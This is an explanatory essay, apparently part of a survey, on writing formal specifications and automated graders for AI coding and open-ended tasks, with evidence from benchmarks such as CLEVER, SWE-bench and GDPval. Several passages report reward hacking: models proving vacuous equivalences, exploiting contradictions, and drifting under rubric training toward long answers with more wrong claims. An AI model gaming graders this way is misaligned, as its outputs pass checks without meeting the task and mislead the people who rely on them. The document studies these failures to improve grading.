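*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) evaluated TiCoder with Python developers. According to Lahiri, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. The difference is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. It also measured how well people judged code, which is only indirect evidence that their answers form a good specification.

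TiCoder finds an ambiguity only if the candidates resolve it differently. If every candidate makes the same mistake, as the patches from 25 coding systems did with Django's numeric passwords, TiCoder generates no question about it. Lahiri adds that generating enough different candidates takes a lot of resources for large pieces of code.

### Comparing with a hidden reference

Another way to check a specification is to prove that it is equivalent to one written by an expert. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this check in a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. A model reads an English description, writes a specification in Lean, and must prove it equivalent to a human-written reference it did not see while writing. It must then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. Thakur and colleagues wanted to avoid the faults of an earlier benchmark, in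 which a program that always returned 0 satisfied the specification of a complicated problem about buying votes.

Each reference took an average of 25 minutes to write and 15 minutes to review, or about 107 hours in total for the 161 tasks. The models tested in 2025 completed at most one of the tasks from start to finish.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER with AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. It judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. For another 13 tasks, the reference was defensible, but so was a different reading of the description. By the audit's standards, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 tasks but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference, so much of the benchmark's apparent difficulty came from its references.

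In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the error was in translating an idea into Lean. The most common slip was writing "and" where the author meant "if ... then". For the largest element, an author might want to say that the result occurs in the list if the list is not empty:

```
ensures |a| > 0 ==> m in a
```

With `&&` instead of `==>`, the line requires the list to be non-empty, so no output is acceptable for an empty list. If the task calls for −1 in that case, checking the input [] with the output −1 would reveal the error.

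Such slips can also make the equivalence proof meaningless. The proof in CLEVER shows that a program satisfies one specification on all inputs exactly when it satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either specification, this is true no matter how different the two are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring a working program for each specification.

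*VERINA* (2025) points out that a developer who already has a sound and complete reference has little reason to generate another specification. The comparison is more useful for testing how well a model writes specifications before anyone relies on it for tasks that have no reference. But that test requires correct references, which *CLEVER* shows are hard to write even for short functions.

### One definition for a whole class of tasks

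For some tasks, an existing program already defines the correct behavior. Someone who translates a program into another language, for example, wants the translation to behave like the original. Because this requirement is the same for every program, an author can define correctness once and generate each task's specification from the source program.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026) applies this to 1,276 textbook statements that AI models translated from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. For each statement, a program generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. The model writes the translation, a tool converts it back into Rocq, and the model proves in Rocq that the result is equivalent to the original statement. People review the rule that generates the theorems, but not each theorem.

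The company reports that the models completed 1,237 statements without help. The other 39 included six especially hard ones that the rest depended on. A person spent about 15 hours on those six, and the models then finished the remaining 33.

A mistake in a shared definition affects every task, and the obvious definition of a correct translation, that the two statements are isomorphic, was wrong. Two types are isomorphic if values of each can be converted to the other and back without losing anything. Under the rules Lean uses for proofs, any two true statements are isomorphic, so the statement "True" would have passed as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

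The grader also checks that the translation does not introduce a contradiction when it fills in details that the source only assumes, because a model could use a contradiction to prove any translation correct. For example, if the source assumes that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, a model could define them as an empty set while still assuming that the set has elements.

A faithful translation also preserves the source's bugs. Theorem Labs tested only translation, but it expects the approach to work for optimisation and refactoring, where behaviour should stay the same, and argues that many new features are largely transformations of existing ones. In a SWE-bench task, the old program cannot specify what the fix must change, only the behaviour it must preserve, which the pass-to-pass tests check.

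### Whether the checks only move the problem

All of these checks depend on something that may be wrong. The user may misjudge an example, SpecRL depends on the program it runs being correct, half of CLEVER's references had faults, and expert reviewers approved a specification that the empty list satisfies. A sceptic could object that every check needs another check, without end.

The objection is right that checks cannot establish with certainty that a specification matches the intended task. But a fallible check is still useful if it catches errors that other checks miss. Suppose each of three checks misses 40% of faulty specifications. If their misses are independent, 6.4% (0.4³) of faulty specifications get past all three, compared with 40% if they all miss the same ones.

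In the work on CLEVER, the choice of check strongly affected how many flawed reference specifications were found. According to Sosso and colleagues, property-based testing of the references had flagged 18 tasks as defective. When the agents in the audit tried to prove programs correct against the references, they exposed only about half of the flawed references, because a correct program can satisfy a specification that is too weak. Comparing each reference with a newly written specification exposed most of the others.

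Independence is hard to achieve when language models write the specifications. In an example from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), the same wrong specification appeared in 8 of 30 attempts and the correct one in 5, so taking the most common answer would have given the wrong specification. The paper proposes having a model formalise the task separately in two languages and accepting the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. In tests on two coding benchmarks, this method accepted a higher proportion of sound and complete specifications than three other methods.

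Using two languages should help most with errors that come from the language itself. Lean and Dafny subtract natural numbers differently, for example, so a specification that is wrong because of Lean's rule would probably disagree with its Dafny counterpart. But a model that misreads the English description may make the same mistake in both languages. CLEVER had both kinds of error, with 48 faulty references containing encoding slips and 21 based on a misreading of the task.

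When two specifications disagree, someone can often reduce the dispute to a concrete case. A user does not need to know any logic to decide whether [] is the right answer for the common elements of [1, 2] and [2, 3]. In practice, the regress of checking one specification against another stops with a person, who may be wrong but has an easier question to answer. Sometimes the person has no answer because the request allows several defensible readings. Someone then has to choose a reading before the grader can be right or wrong.

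### When a specification stops being short

One reading is not enough to check even a short specification. The other common reply to the regress objection is that people can review a short specification more easily than a long program, and this is true of the two-line specification for the largest element. But most of CLEVER's references describe small, self-contained functions, and half of the references were faulty after review. A short specification takes little time to review, so several people can check it and try examples.

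A specification's relevant length includes every definition it relies on. One CLEVER task uses Python's `eval` to evaluate an arithmetic expression. Lean has no equivalent, so Thakur and colleagues had to define how to interpret the expression before they could state the right answer. Sosso and colleagues later found a fault in one of the task's helper definitions.

The proof's length matters much less, because a program checks the proof. Theorem Labs estimates that its translations needed about 215,000 lines of equivalence proofs. People need to review the definition of equivalence and trust the tools that apply it.

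Specifications are also longer when tasks come from real software. In SWE-Proof, they typically run to more than 100 lines, and a reviewer has to understand each one along with the part of the project it describes.

Some tasks have no short specification. The MD5 checksum, a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, is defined by the steps that compute it. Thakur and colleagues note that its specification would have to describe that exact computation. Reviewing the specification would then take about as much work as reviewing the program. Comparing the program's outputs with those of an established MD5 implementation would be a better check than another read-through.

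## Whether open-ended tasks can be formally specified

Unlike computing an MD5 checksum, writing a useful report has no definite right answer. People have views about which reports are useful, but no procedure settles the matter. Even so, every automatic grader, including one that grades reports, already has a formal specification in one sense.

### A specification that only names a judge

Suppose a company grades reports with a judge model, which is a language model that reads an output and returns a score from 1 to 10:

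```
def grade(report):
    return 1.0 if judge(report) >= 7 else 0.0
```

The specification requires `grade` to return 1.0 exactly when `judge` returns at least 7. If the company fixes the judge's weights, prompt and random seed, and the judge's arithmetic is reproducible, then `judge` is a deterministic function and the set of accepted reports is well defined. The proof that the code meets the specification is one line long, because the code repeats the specification.

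The proof assumes only that `judge` returns a number, so it supports no conclusion about the report's quality. It would also work if `judge` returned the number of vowels in the report. In the earlier notation, G Δ S is empty, and S Δ I contains every mistake the judge makes.

The more interesting question is whether one person can write a specification, and another can review it, without relying on the judgment that the grader replaces. The sorting specification passes this test because a reviewer who has never seen a submission can read the condition, try the empty list and notice the missing clause. With `judge(report) >= 7`, the reviewer can read only the model's weights, which may be billions of numbers. The reviewer can look for reports that the judge scores wrongly, but has to judge the reports to recognise them, and finding one does not identify a clause to correct.

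The criterion "The client would be satisfied with this report" also fails the test. It may be true or false of each report, but nobody can apply it without asking the client.

### How much of each task an author can state

A reviewable specification can cover much more of the intended result for some tasks than for others. The linters in the table are programs that check code for style errors and common mistakes.

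| Task | Conditions an author can state formally | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number n | The factors are prime and their product is n | Nothing |
| Translating a program | The output matches the original's on every input | Readability, speed, bugs in the original |
| Fixing a reported issue | The reported case works and the old tests still pass | Related cases, choices the issue leaves open |
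| Writing maintainable code | The linter reports no errors and the tests reach every line | Whether later developers can understand and change the code |
| Writing a useful report | The totals add up, the sources exist and the length is within the limit | Whether the report answers the reader's question |
| Doing good research | The code reproduces the results and the proofs check | Whether the claim is new, important and true beyond the data |

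Factoring is the easiest case because the formal condition is exactly what the person wants. A checker can also confirm that 91 = 7 × 13 without having the answer in advance.

An author could write dozens of formal conditions for a report, but the conditions for tasks lower in the table cover less of what matters. Maintainability, for example, depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. A 50-line limit on functions is meant as a stand-in for maintainability, but a programmer can satisfy it by cutting a 90-line function in half and naming the pieces `part1` and `part2`, which makes the code harder to follow.

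Some research tasks produce results that can be checked completely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepts only algebraically valid results. People had chosen the problem and knew how to recognise a solution before the search began.

Most systems that try to automate a whole research project have no such check. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Reproducibility is one of the few parts of research that a program can check, yet many developers don't release what that check requires. Only 38% report any method for establishing that a result is new, although the researchers who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks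 than about released files.

### Patches that pass the tests but are not ready to merge

Two METR studies compare tests with human review of code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve 18 issues from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged none ready to merge.

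Eleven of the 15 patches had already failed the tests, so only the other four show what the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four patches, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original maintainers had needed for each of the 18 tasks.

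Four patches are too few to support a general conclusion, but METR ran a larger study in 2026. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore reports merge rates as a percentage of this baseline, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its patches. On this scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half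 of the patches that passed the tests.

Only some of these rejections reveal an unstated requirement. The maintainers rejected some patches that did not resolve the issue or that broke other code. These were false accepts that better tests might have caught. They rejected other patches for poor quality, such as verbose code or code that did not follow the project's conventions. Quality problems became more prominent between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The merge rate hardly improved, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality.

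Estimates of what a model can do depend heavily on the standard used. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success is judged by the tests, and about 8 minutes when it is judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take a similar amount of time. The gap may also be different for current models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study.

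Some of the missing requirements would be easy to state. Many projects already run a linter on every proposed change, and a benchmark could do the same. METR also thinks better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems, since the agents had one attempt and received no feedback. The studies therefore show that SWE-bench leaves out much of what maintainers want, but they leave open whether it could be written down.

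The reviews of the gold patches are harder to explain that way. The maintainers refused almost a third of these patches, even though their own projects had accepted them. On average, they rated the gold patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the disagreements probably concerned finishing touches. The review was also artificial, because the issues were old and the usual automated checks were unavailable. Still, anyone specifying "ready to merge" would have to side with one maintainer against another in some of these cases.

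### The case against a complete specification

People often discover what they want only when they see a result. Herbert Simon described this in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), where his main example is an architect designing a house. The client and architect start with a few requirements and no definite test for a finished design. As the work proceeds, they look at each partial design and notice requirements that neither had mentioned. Simon thought that such a problem gradually gains structure as someone solves it.

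In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that "wicked" problems, such as urban crime, have no definitive formulation, because how people describe the problem depends on the solution they have in mind. They also argued that a planner can never say that such a problem is solved. In their view, proposals are better or worse rather than true or false, and the groups they affect judge them by different standards.

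The same thing happens with smaller tasks. Suppose a manager asks why sales fell last year. The report correctly explains that a competitor cut its prices, and the manager then realises that she needed to know whether to close a shop. A specification written before the report could have captured her request perfectly and still missed what she needed. In the earlier notation, her reading of the output changed the set I.

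Experts also disagree when the request is clear. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts in each occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts rated 89% of the prompts as well specified. Yet agreement between two experts who graded the same work averaged only 70.8%. This measure counts identical verdicts as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win or loss as one half. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would average 50%.

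Some of this disagreement may arise because the two pieces of work were about equally good. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. But close comparisons depend on how much weight a grader gives to accuracy, layout or style, and a clear prompt does not usually determine those weights.

In the forum thread *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?*, one contributor raises a different objection, arguing that safety properties cannot be proven because they are "statements about the world, not about mathematical objects". Suppose an engineering report claims that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. An engineer can prove from a set of equations that the stress stays below a limit, but the bridge may have a crack that the equations don't include.

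This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the requirements and knew them in advance, whereas Simon's argument concerns what people know when they set the task. Together they make a complete specification of a report or a research project seem unachievable, but an author can still state some of the requirements.

### Conditions that every good output must meet

A partial specification can rule out definite failures. Let N be the set of outputs that meet a necessary condition, such as "every source in the report exists". If the condition really is necessary, every good report belongs to N, so I ⊆ N. Now let J be the set of reports that a judge model would pass, and change the grader so that it accepts only reports that belong to both J and N. Then

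$$(J\cap N)\setminus I\;\subseteq\;J\setminus I\qquad\text{and}\qquad I\setminus(J\cap N)\;=\;I\setminus J.$$

The first part means that the extra condition adds no false accepts and may remove some, and the second means that it leaves the false rejects unchanged. Suppose the judge passes 60 reports, of which 15 are bad, and 6 of the bad ones cite sources that do not exist. The extra check rejects those 6, so the grader passes 54 reports, of which 9 are bad. The share of passed reports that are bad falls from one in four to one in six.

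The benefit depends on the condition being necessary, meaning that every good report meets it. A program that checks sources against an incomplete database will reject some good reports. Even a necessary condition is a poor reward by itself, because a blank page passes by citing no false sources, just as an empty list passes a check that its elements are in order.

Contracts and technical standards can turn vague aims into conditions of this kind. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, for example, do not leave it to each designer to decide whether text stands out enough from its background. They define the contrast ratio

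$$\frac{L_1+0.05}{L_2+0.05},$$

where L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and the darker colour on a scale from 0 to 1. Black text on white has a ratio of 21, and the guidelines' middle level requires at least 4.5 for ordinary text. A program can check this, and a designer can review the number without trusting anybody's taste. A page can still meet the standard and be unreadable because its sentences are confusing.

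Standards are a partial answer to Simon's argument. If people discover a requirement when they see a result, they can write it down for the next task. The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro did this when they added the missing rule about application names on a Mac. Rittel and Webber would object that every wicked problem is essentially unique, so what people learn from one may not apply to the next. Refining a standard over time should therefore work better for accessible web pages, which designers make by the million, than for a decision about where to build a motorway.

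### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that safety concerns the world. They propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's environment behaves, and a safety specification states the property the system must have. A verifier then establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

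The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification, but it does not have to describe everything. Where feasible, it should also allow for more possibilities than can really occur.

Consider a warehouse robot that must not hit a person standing still. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows down at a rate of at least a, it stops within a distance of

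$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres to stop. A verifier could prove that the robot never hits anyone if it always starts reacting while the person is more than 1.2 metres away. But if a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 2.2 metres and can hit someone, although the theorem remains true of the model. A more cautious model that assumes the lower braking rate would cover both floors, but the robot would have to react to people at a greater distance.

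The general argument again takes the form of sets. Let W be everything that can really happen when the robot runs, M everything that the model allows, and Φ everything that the specification counts as safe. Then

$$W\subseteq M\ \text{ and }\ M\subseteq\Phi\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W\subseteq\Phi.$$

The verifier proves that M ⊆ Φ. No proof establishes that W ⊆ M, because that depends on the physical behavior of floors and brakes, so the contributor to the forum thread is right that proof alone is not enough. However, the proof replaces the broad question of whether the robot is safe with narrower ones that engineers can investigate, for example by measuring how well the brakes work on a wet floor.

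Validation is harder when the world model is a neural network trained on data. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. A model of the warehouse could predict 99.9% of braking distances correctly and still be wrong whenever the floor is wet.

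*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analyzed and whose errors can be measured. It is a research proposal that draws on results for parts of the problem. Even a carefully measured error rate applies only to the situations in which it was measured, and an agent that plans with the model may encounter others.

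For grading, this approach suits failures that a world model can represent as events, such as a collision or a leak of private data. It helps much less with judging whether a report is useful. The world model would have to predict what readers do with the report, and someone would still have to specify which of their reactions make it useful.

### Expert graders and judge models

GDPval relies mainly on human experts to grade work such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. The experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model for each of the 220 tasks, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. That is expensive for a benchmark and impractical for training, where a model may produce millions of outputs.

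Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. They do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it could not grade them reliably, and it agreed less with experts when grading work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs.

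The small difference in agreement can therefore be misleading. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon.$$

Here r_true is the real quality of the output, B is the judge's bias (for instance, towards long answers), and ε is random noise. If experts disagree mostly because of noise, their errors tend to cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, but a judge's bias towards one company's models remains however many comparisons it makes.

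A judge's errors also matter more when people use it to choose between outputs. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse what happens when someone generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Let G be an output's true quality and P its score, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is independent of the scores. Choosing the highest P does not affect the average of Z, which is 0, so the expected quality of the chosen output is

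$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\ldots,P_N)].$$

The highest of 16 scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing with a perfect judge would therefore raise quality by about 1.77 standard deviations, and choosing with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality would raise it by about 0.88.

In this model, an imperfect judge slows progress but never makes it harmful. Real errors can be worse, because a judge may give its highest scores to outputs that exploit its weaknesses. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with small programs made from six commands. When they selected from 2,048 programs by running them, the selected program gave the right output in 83% of test cases. When they used a learned judge that looked only at surface features, accuracy rose as the number of programs increased to about 512, then fell to 10%, close to the 8%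 for a program picked at random.

With a richer set of programs, the learned judge's results levelled off instead of collapsing. Reddy M and Karmakar describe their experiments as deliberately minimal, but the small case shows that more choice can make the result worse even without training.

### Rubrics under training

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, each with a weight. A judge model decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

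$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 otherwise. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and the last, it scores 0.7.

A rubric is easier to review than a single score from a judge. A doctor can read the criteria for a medical question and notice that they omit a dangerous drug interaction. But a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" still requires judgment. Proving that the program adds up the weights correctly would not show that any score s_k is right.

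In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

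At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last one. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
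| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Agreement of 83% may not be good enough for training. By the end of the medical run, the panel disagreed with about two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's judgments that the model had newly satisfied a criterion. The most common error was to mark a criterion with two requirements as satisfied when the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two could prevent some of these errors.

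The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced this problem, but the panel's preference reversed when it compared answers without the rubrics. With the rubrics, the three models on the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without them, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 for completeness, but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

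Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are responsible. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or bore a reader. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

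In the earlier notation, a training judge that misapplies the rubric contributes to G Δ S, and a rubric that leaves out conciseness contributes to S Δ I. The evidence against the rubrics is weaker than the evidence against the judges. Language models, not people, made the comparisons without rubrics, and the researchers trained only one model per configuration.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then checked the results on questions from other sources using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On difficult medical questions, the largest model's score under Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score under GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

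They tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of its criteria at each training step. For example, a model that has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary then does not always get credit for being "well organised". This helped but did not stop the decline. On science questions, Claude's score for the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria missing. The peaks were similar, so stopping training earlier would also have given much of the benefit.

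*RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training begins. This resembles the checks on formal specifications and addresses S Δ I directly, whereas dropout does not change the wording of any criterion.

Stopping early requires a way to recognise the peak, and Mahmoud and colleagues found one that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. In all four main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest rubric score. The method can therefore indicate when a model has stopped improving on the rubric. However, the panel's score depends on the same rubric, so agreement with it is not evidence that the method would detect a missing criterion.
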